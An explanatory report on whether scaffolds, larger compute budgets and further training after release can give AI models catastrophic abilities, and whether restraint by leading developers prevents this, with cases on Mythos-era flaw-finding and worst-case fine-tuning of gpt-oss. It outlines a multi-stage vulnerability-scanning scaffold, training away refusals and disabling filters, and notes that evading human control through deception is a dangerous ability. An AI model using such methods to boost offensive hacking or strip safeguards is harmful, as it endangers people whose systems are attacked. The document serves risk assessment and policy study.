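# Whether a Released AI System Could Be Given a Catastrophic Capability, and Whether Restraint by Earlier Developers Could Prevent It

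## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can become more capable after its developer has released it. Other people can connect the model to tools, write software that lets it work through a task in many steps, or train it further, and any of these may bring out abilities that the developer never tested for. Some researchers and commentators therefore argue that caution among the leading developers cannot keep a dangerous system from appearing. Enough capability is already in circulation, they say, that if one company stops, somebody else can carry on from the same point. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its model Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of such caution.

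### How a model becomes an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of making a general-purpose model. Developers first gather and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In the main training run, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever its output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights. They make up the model, so anyone who has them can run and alter it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it.

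Later training uses much less computing power. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics. Developers also use later training to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Another method, distillation, trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have needed only 1,000 such examples.

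Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute. Recent models do better on hard problems when they use more of it on intermediate steps before answering.

People seldom use a bare model, which can only return text. If someone asks it to repair a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday after 29 February, it can suggest a correction, but the person must paste it in and test it. A scaffold is software around the model that does these steps instead. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, here one for opening files and one for running the program's tests. When the model names a file, the scaffold opens it and sends back the contents. When the model replies with a corrected line, the scaffold inserts it and runs the tests. If they fail, the scaffold sends the model the error message and the model produces a different correction, until the tests pass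 or the budget runs out. An agent is a model with a scaffold that pursues a task over many steps in this way, without a person directing each one.

None of this changes the model's weights. If the owner gives the scaffold a web browser, a file of notes on what has already failed, or fifty attempts instead of five, the agent may fix a fault it could not fix the day before, even though the model is the same. Scaffolds are also used outside programming. *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one that connected GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to the game Minecraft. One module turned the game's images into text and an interface carried out the model's commands. The resulting player could make diamond pickaxes from scratch.

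Such additions are generally called post-training enhancements, meaning any improvements made after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The category includes improvements made by the developer before release and by outsiders afterwards, but the argument about restraint concerns only those made by outsiders. This distinction matters more than it did in 2023. Asking a model to reason step by step was then a technique that users had discovered. Developers now train models to do this before release, so outsiders cannot get the same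 gain again.

### Open and closed release

A developer can share a finished model to very different degrees. The table uses the scale and examples from Bengio and colleagues.

| Form of release | Example | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing, unless they steal the weights | Nothing to withdraw |
| Through one app | Midjourney v7 | Use it by hand | Yes |
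| Through a programming interface | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Build scaffolds around it | Yes |
| Interface with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Build scaffolds and train it further, on the developer's terms | Yes |
| Weights open to download | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Run, copy and retrain it, and remove its safeguards | No |

Models in the first four rows are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and others reach the model, if at all, through the developer's service. Those in the last row are open-weight. Most are not open source in the programmer's sense, since the developer publishes neither the training data nor the training code. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, correct a flaw for everyone at once and bar a user who misbehaves. The developer of an open-weight model loses these abilities once the weights are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging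 Face can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights still has them.

Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Where the argument came from

The argument took shape in spring 2023 around programs that are now of historical interest. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, free software that took a goal in plain English, used GPT-4 to split it into subgoals, and worked through them using web searches and files. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time. Both ran roughly the same loop as the calendar example, but usually with no outside test of success. The scaffold relied on the model's own output to decide whether a subgoal was complete.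 Errors compounded, and AutoGPT often repeated the same step indefinitely.

Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain directs its own thinking for some twenty years, responded within days in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). (LLM stands for large language model.) Herd wrote that BabyAGI took about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code, and inferred that improvements might come just as easily. Anyone could now start an agent and give it any goal. Someone had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity, which Herd thought "too stupid to get very far". Herd expected the internet to be full of such agents within a year.

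Beren Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (11 April 2023) compares the model to a computer's processor, the prompt to its working memory and the scaffold to the program that runs on it. Processors are expensive to develop and only a handful of firms make them, while almost anyone can write a program. Millidge expected the same division with language models, with scaffolds becoming the main place where many scattered people innovate. Millidge also gave two reasons to doubt how far these people would get: pre-training fixes much of a model's behaviour, and single steps were so unreliable that long chains of them tended to go wrong.

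Herd expressed a similar reservation in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), published a week later. Herd predicted that individuals and small businesses would contribute to progress because computing costs were low, but thought their contributions were unlikely to lead all the way from the models of the day to one that could threaten human existence. In a later review appended to the first post, Herd concedes that agents had improved more slowly than expected. Step-by-step reasoning worked poorly until companies trained models specially for it, as OpenAI did with o1 and DeepSeek with R1, and agents struggled to read web pages until they could use vision. Both remedies came largely from companies that train models, so the obstacles in that first round were mostly in the models themselves, and hobbyists writing scaffolds could do little about them.

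In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues named three difficulties for regulators in *Frontier AI Regulation*: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a model in use can fail, and models proliferate. They compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available, and concluded that regulation must also cover what happens after release. By 2026 the dispute was largely about open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

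### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A model's capabilities are not fixed at release.
2. Adding to them is cheap enough for many actors.
3. Some capability within reach by this route would be catastrophic.
4. Weights and techniques spread, so others arrive where the restrained developer stopped.
5. Nobody can recall released weights.

Therefore restraint by earlier developers does not by itself prevent a catastrophic system from appearing.

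Restraint here means a developer's choice not to train, release or fully open a model, although it could. A catastrophic capability is one that would let a user, or the system itself, cause mass death or harm on a similar scale.

The calendar agent illustrates the claim that capabilities are not fixed at release, which hardly anyone disputes. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed for an enhancement typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They did not count human labour, so the claim that enhancement is "cheap enough for many actors" is better supported for computing costs than for the skilled work involved.

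The argument depends mostly on premise 3, since a stranger who can easily make an agent better at fixing calendars endangers nobody. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of sufficiently dangerous abilities: enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, catastrophic offensive hacking, and evading human control through deception. Whether any such ability is "within reach" depends on the starting model. The claim could be that models already public would suffice with the right scaffold or fine-tuning, or only that models public in a few years will. The first, stronger claim assumes a large overhang, a stock of unused hardware, models or methods that permits a sudden advance once someone uses it. If that overhang exists, halting new training runs would not remove the danger. Otherwise, someone still has to train a stronger model, so restraint by developers could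 make a difference.

Diffusion is the spread of capability to more developers and users. It can happen when other companies train comparable models themselves, and some speed up the work by distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers. Researchers measure diffusion as a capability lag, the time between a model at the frontier (the most capable models in existence) reaching a level and some other group of models reaching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) found that two open-weight models performed about as well on a set of narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four and five months before them. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself take a developer past the frontier. Outsiders have nothing to copy if a developer never trains the stronger model or never lets them query it.

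Because a released model cannot be recalled, its spread is permanent. Release also defeats defences that rely on restricting access. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), a forum post, points out that keeping bad actors away from a model is workable when the model is closed but not when they can download it anonymously. Still, the conclusion could hold without the premise that recall is impossible, because if rivals can train an equivalent model, recalling the old one makes little difference.

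Much writing on the subject uses "contain" in two senses. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes released open-weight models as impossible to contain, meaning that nobody can keep the capability from people who would misuse it. The word can also mean confining a running system, an engineering task known as sandboxing. The owner of the calendar agent, for example, might let it work only on a copy of the program, on a machine with no internet connection, so that a bad command damages nothing else. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to confine it, so a laboratory could confine its own agent perfectly while thousands of people ran the same weights without a sandbox.

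### Insufficient or useless

The conclusion includes the words "by itself", which limit it to the weak claim that restraint is not sufficient to prevent the outcome. Many readers drop those words, and can then easily take the conclusion to mean something much stronger, that restraint achieves nothing and the same harm comes at the same time and on the same scale whatever the careful developer does.

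Suppose a company finishes a model in January, discovers that it can break into well-defended networks, and does not release it. In June a rival publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The weak claim is then true, since restraint did not stop the capability from reaching the public. The strong claim depends on what people did between January and June. If software makers used those months to repair the flaws that the first model had found, the June model had fewer flaws to exploit. If they did nothing, the delay may have achieved very little. The rival's release is the same in both cases, so evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one. Proof that the five months saved lives would also not show that restraint was enough.

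Some of the most pessimistic writing on open models supports only the weak claim. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), another forum post, estimates the lead gained from current safety work at "somewhere between a few months and a couple of years" and calls it insufficient, which concedes that the work has some benefit. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* allows that a slowdown could reduce the risk of leading laboratories losing control of their own systems. The post focuses on catastrophes that require less capability, which open models might make possible in the meantime. It also suggests that open models may be more dangerous during a slowdown than without one. If so, restraint could do harm, but that is a further claim that would need its own evidence.

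Establishing the strong claim requires showing that the delay gives defenders nothing they can use, and that the followers would have arrived just as soon without the leader's outputs to learn from. Developers have a motive to believe the claim even without such evidence. A company about to publish a model can reason that similar models are already available, so its own adds almost no danger. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk of a release, and warn that small increments can add up to a large total even when each looks acceptable. If every developer in turn reasons that its own restraint would change nothing, their releases together produce much of the spread that premise 4 describes.

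## How much can scaffolding add to a model that does not change?

A scaffold can multiply a model's success rate on one task and leave it unchanged on another. The difference depends mostly on how often the model gets a single step right and whether the scaffold can check if a result is correct.

### What a scaffold does

Tools give a model abilities that generating text alone does not, as the file and test tools did for the calendar agent. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a small model trained to call tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size, on questions of fact, arithmetic and dates, but its translations hardly improved even though it had a translation tool. In another project, researchers connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot, and the agent synthesised several chemicals.

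External memory lets a model work with more text than it can read at once. When a long task exceeds that limit, the scaffold has the model summarise the early part before removing it, saves the summary, and puts relevant passages back into the model's input when needed. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the programs it writes and uses them to build longer ones.

A scaffold can also split a task among copies of a model. One copy breaks the task into parts, each of the others receives only one part to work on, and the scaffold combines the results. Parsel, a system from 2023, does this for programming. One model describes each function the program needs in plain words and writes tests for it. A second model writes multiple versions of each function, and ordinary software then searches for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in one programming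 benchmark, while neither of two earlier systems had solved more than 14.5%.

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question many times and pick one answer. The scaffold may choose the most common answer, have a second model score the candidates, or run each one against a test. It can use the same idea within a task, as in the calendar example, by checking a step and retrying it if it fails, before a later step builds on the mistake.

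### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2% and n is 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A developer who tests the model once on such a task will probably see it fail and may well call it harmless, even though someone who runs it a hundred times will probably succeed.

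A scaffold can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task by checking each step. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 90% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the scaffold checks every step and allows up to three attempts at it, a step fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens one time in a thousand. The chance of finishing the task is then 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. Most steps succeed on the first attempt, so the agent makes about 22 attempts on average instead of 20. If the scaffold checked only the final result, the agent would need about thirty complete runs, or some 600 steps, to reach the same 98%.

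Both calculations assume that attempts fail independently of each other and that the checker is never wrong. Neither assumption is safe.

The formula overstates how much repeated attempts help, because it assumes that attempts are independent and have equal chances of success. A 2% success rate over a hundred tasks may mean that the model has a small chance on every task. It may also mean that the model always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, in which case a hundred attempts at each still give 2%. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, solved 2.0% of a set of hacking exercises with one attempt and 3.0% with two, where the formula gives almost 4.0%. A version with further training went from 7.7% to 9.6%, well below the 14.8% that the formula gives.

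A faulty checker lowers the success rate just as much. If the checker in the hundred-attempt example also passes 5% of wrong answers, it will pass about two right answers and five wrong ones, and a user who takes the first answer that passes will be right only 29% of the time. In the twenty-step chain, a checker that passes 20% of wrong results lowers the success rate from 98% to 64%.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the value of a reliable checker. The team, most of it at AISI, let models resubmit their answers up to 999 times, either with feedback on whether each answer was right or with only a confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with the feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain overstates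 the benefit to a real user, because the team counted a question as solved if any submission was right, and a user would have to know which one. On a medical benchmark, models sometimes replaced a correct answer with a worse one.

Scaffolding therefore helps more with tasks where success is easy to check. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and trying a stolen password shows whether it opens the account. But finding out whether a laboratory procedure works generally requires carrying it out, so testing a hundred candidate procedures requires a hundred experiments.

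### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues calculate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain by first measuring the score of a model trained with compute C when it uses the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The table gives one example of each of their five types of enhancement.

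| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
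| Choosing among solutions | A second model scores 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Small model trained on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) illustrates how such numbers are calculated. For a programming problem, it explores up to eight stages with five candidates at each. It calls the model once to write each candidate and once to reflect on it, for up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls, compared with one for a model without scaffolding. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems when GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples. By common estimates, GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold's gain is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

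Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million. At that price, the usual one-time cost of an enhancement, under 1% of training, comes to less than $500,000, and the cheapest cases, at 0.01%, would have cost $5,000. Getting a tenfold gain through training would have cost about $500 million, if the price rises in proportion to the compute. LATS needs no training, but a problem that costs one cent to run on the bare model costs 80 cents with LATS. That increase matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers, but very little to someone who wants a single task done.

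These figures are dated, since they describe models from 2023 and before, and they were rough even when new. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took scores from the papers that announced each technique, whose writers had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Some of the larger models in the comparisons had been trained inefficiently, which exaggerates the compute needed to match an enhancement. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, a fitted line gave a gain of 1,200,000, and the team concedes that some of its estimates look implausible. A huge gain may only mean that extra training does little to improve scores on that test. The gains also can't be multiplied together, because two techniques often fix the same mistakes.

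The measure is also undefined where scaffolds matter most. A bare model cannot operate a laboratory robot however long its developer trains it, so C′ does not exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no figure for several agents.

Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to use the survey to forecast how quickly such gains accumulate after a release. They call their estimates very rough, because they guessed many parameters and relied on an "average task" that they admit is ill-defined. Their main finding was that the data did not support a forecast. They asked for experiments on how enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of converting gains into compute.

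### The same model in different scaffolds

More recent work mostly skips the conversion and compares scores directly. The best-studied case is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, where an agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) sorts the entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, appears in nine scaffolds and fixes between 168 and 317 of 500 bugs, a spread of almost 30 percentage points. Among all models with at least two scaffolds, the median spread is 15.6 points. When teams later resubmitted the same scaffold with the same model, the scores differed by a median of 5.4 points, so some of the spread is noise or unannounced revision.

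The difference in scores between scaffolds shrinks with stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a more careful test on a harder set of 642 programming tasks. They put three open-weight models into three scaffolds each, with the same time limit and no internet access. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was chance variation between runs. The scaffold did change the cost of running the models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the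 word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

This result is too narrow to show that scaffolds have stopped mattering. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solve more than 95% of these tasks, which leaves little room for improvement, but on the 51 hardest tasks Inkling solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another. All three scaffolds were also competent, and each let the model run commands and see the results. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much a scaffold adds to a bare model, which cannot change a file.

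Elsewhere the gaps are still wide. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark project in which changing the scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) finds a 27-point difference for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but that is only four tasks out of fifteen, each tried once.

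The security company Semgrep reports the largest difference between scaffolds, in a test much closer to the dangers at issue. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) counts how many of 144 known flaws a system finds in four programs. The flaws are of a common type that lets users open other people's records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter, because its own product is among those it tested. But there is a plausible reason for the result. An agent looking for flaws it has not been told about must search a large program without the rough location that a bug report gives, and Semgrep credits its results to a scaffold that selects what the model reads.

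*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that a new scaffold may change which tasks a model solves without raising its average score. A company choosing a product would count that as no improvement, but an attacker who needs only one particular task solved can try several scaffolds and keep whichever works.

### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold constant and varied how many tokens a model could use. Raising the token budget far above its usual level added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though they used only twelve of them. It added 1.3 points on one programming benchmark and 0.3 each on another programming benchmark and a medical one. The usual budgets for the programming benchmarks were already large.

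Hacking showed no such ceiling. On 71 exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets also raised success on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, but brought no meaningful gain on BOTS v1, where agents do the work of a security team's analysts. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, cheap computing power helps attackers more than it helps the analysts who investigate attacks. The pattern may not apply to defenders who search their own code for flaws before an attack, since their work is much like the attacker's.

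### Could small models have found the flaws credited to Mythos?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Its showcase examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an attacker full control of a machine, and a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Anthropic's scaffold was simple. According to the account quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Anthropic put the model and the program's source code in a container cut off from the internet and told the model, in effect, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The scaffold also relied on repetition, with about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which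 run it would be.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, responded within days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, tested eight small or cheap models by giving them the single function that contained each flaw, with some explanation of what the code was for. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. One of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw. This test was much easier than what Mythos had done, because somebody had already found the right function among millions of lines, and the OpenBSD prompt even mentioned the kind of arithmetic that causes the flaw. The results therefore don't support the conclusion commentators drew, that small models could do what Mythos had done. When Fort later showed models the repaired FreeBSD function, most of them still reported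 a flaw in it, so recognising the original flaw did not show that those models could tell flawed code from safe code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five publicly available models without the hints, including three leading closed ones. It gave each model the whole file containing each flaw, eight times, and none found the complete answer. Several did much better when given only the right function, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism every time. However, eight runs are too few to settle much, since a model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all eight about two times in three. Anthropic had made a thousand runs. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 did find the OpenBSD flaw in Vidoc's own set-up, for less than $30 per file.

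Fort then built a scaffold to do the searching. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes about 1,700 lines of code that pass every file of a program through the same stages:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file: what it does, where outside data enters, and which stores of data have a fixed size.
2. A second call uses the briefing, along with worked examples of common flaws, to look for flaws.
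3. Further calls review each suspected flaw several times and search the rest of the program for evidence against it.

With Fort's scaffold, GPT-5.4 found the known flaw in the FreeBSD file in all three runs. In Semgrep's test, the same model was given the same whole file and a plain prompt, and it produced only a partial answer in two of eight runs. The two companies scored answers differently, and Fort's prompts were tuned to this family of flaws, but no public evidence comes much closer to showing how much a scaffold helps a model find a real vulnerability. Two open-weight models, one of them the 3.6-billion model, also found the flaw with Fort's scaffold, one in two of three runs and the other in all three.

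Fort also ran the scanner on the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, and it reported hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort and colleagues examined the 30 to 40 that scored highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same component as the Mythos flaw. Another had apparently been in the code for about 26 years, though its severity was still undecided. All the scans and tests together cost under $100. But the scanner reliably caught only a handful of fifteen flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, and Fort does not claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

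An independent researcher repeated part of this on open-weight models that run on one consumer graphics card. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, the scanner worked through about fifty FreeBSD files, and both models seemed to miss the famous flaw. One of them, Gemma, had described a safety check that the code does not contain. But Gemma found the flaw in all seventeen repeat scans of the file, so the first miss was bad luck. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 flaws, of which only one was real, and it was not the famous one. The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code. This reduced the 30 reports to 5, and the famous flaw, tested separately, passed the new stage in all five tries. The researcher did not change the models' weights, and the whole project cost about $12.

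The evidence so far is about finding flaws. An attacker must also build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and for this step the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold. Fort asked the small models how they would fit an attack into the little space that the FreeBSD flaw allows. They made plausible suggestions but did not find Mythos's solution, and nobody tested the suggestions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability a step-change over earlier models. The paper comes from Anthropic, but outside measurements support it. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control on 16 to 18 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one or two.

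Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws for the same money, because Anthropic's partners had begun spending far more on searching at the same time. The clearer advantage was that the model raised fewer false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's ability to build exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Fort's scaffold had to approximate that proof by collecting repeated rounds of opinion on whether a flaw was real.

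### Whether scaffolds add ability or only reveal it

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still object that a scaffold creates no new ability, because Gemma could always recognise the FreeBSD flaw and the extra stages only brought that ability out. The arithmetic partly supports this objection, since if p is zero then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is zero for every n. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it had used its 100 million tokens, which the team interprets as a limit of the model. Most newer models were still advancing.

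Scaffolding can do more than draw out what is already in a model's weights. It can supply new information, such as the result of a web search or a chemical reaction, and checking each step of a twenty-step plan may let the plan succeed where the model alone almost never would. Whether a capability comes from the model or the scaffolding makes no difference to a person whose network is broken into, because the harm comes from the whole system. A developer who tests the model without scaffolding, or tests it once with a small budget, is therefore not measuring the system a determined attacker will use.

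Whether scaffolds reveal abilities a model already has or add new ones matters for deciding what to release. If they mostly reveal abilities, a developer can find most of them before release by spending enough on testing. If they add abilities, part of the danger depends on tools that nobody has built yet, so testing before release gives only a lower bound on the danger. The evidence is mixed, so a careful developer would have to assume that scaffolds do some of both.

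Extra attempts also soon add little. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit up to 999 times, the models got nine tenths of the benefit by the fourteenth submission at the latest, and by the third or fourth on several benchmarks. Stronger models also gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. A developer who withholds a stronger model therefore withholds both its higher score and the larger gain outsiders would get from every scaffold they built around it.

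What this means for restraint depends on the task. In spring 2026, released models had an overhang in finding software flaws. Once somebody had written the scaffold, models that anyone could download were finding bugs in a major operating system for less than the price of a dinner. Nobody had shown anything comparable for building exploits. The large advance there came with a new model, and while its developer withheld it, outsiders had no scaffold that could replace it.

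## How much can further training add after release?

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot help with a step that the model never gets right. Further training changes the weights and can enable the model to get such a step right. In spring 2026, scaffolds failed to supply the ability to build exploits, but that summer further training gave an open-weight model much of that ability.

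### What a holder of the weights can do

The simplest way to train a finished model further is to fine-tune it on more text, such as textbooks on one subject or worked examples of one kind of task. However, someone has to find or write that text.

Reinforcement learning requires tasks whose results a program can check, but not written answers. To improve the model behind the calendar agent, someone could collect a thousand faulty programs, each with its own tests, and have the model attempt each repair 64 times. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that passed the tests, and the next round starts with the new weights. After enough rounds, the model may make repairs on its first attempt that used to take it fifty, and it keeps that improvement in any scaffold.

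Reinforcement learning needs a few successes to start from, because if every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, which is enough. A model with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never succeed. Trainers get around this with easier tasks or rewards for partial progress, which build on what the model can already do sometimes. A stronger starting model therefore helps whoever trains it next a great deal.

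Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the developer runs the training and can refuse a job. Even so, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several research teams brought out harmful behaviour through these services. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need permission. They choose the data and the reward, train for as long as they can pay, and can easily switch off any filter the developer supplied with the model. They can also train away the model's refusals with little loss of ability.

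Only a rough comparison with the cost of the base model is possible. According to a press release, *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI*, the Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion of its weights for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, which gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

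If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 4.75 million chip-hours and costs a little under $10 million. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions because that total also covers staff, data, failed experiments and all later training. A person who downloads the weights benefits from all of this spending without paying for it.

On the same assumptions, $1 million rents about a tenth of the computing used in pre-training. The enhancements of 2023 typically needed less than a hundredth. By that standard, an outsider with a few million dollars has enough computing, and is more likely to lack good tasks, reliable checks and people who know how to run the training.

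### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI had to consider such an outsider before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of how dangerous someone could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and then tested it.

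The team imagined an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate it, the team used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. The training tasks were biology questions from public and internal collections, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave the model a command line, a browser and 264 exercises from security competitions, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

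Biology scores rose substantially. Part of the rise came from the model answering questions it had previously declined, and much of the rest came from the browser. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the other three internal tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. It usually outscored the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but often by a margin within the noise.

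Further training hardly changed gpt-oss's hacking scores. The model did slightly better on the professional exercises, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts, and having the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code on a private machine, but doing so on somebody else's live network would probably attract notice.

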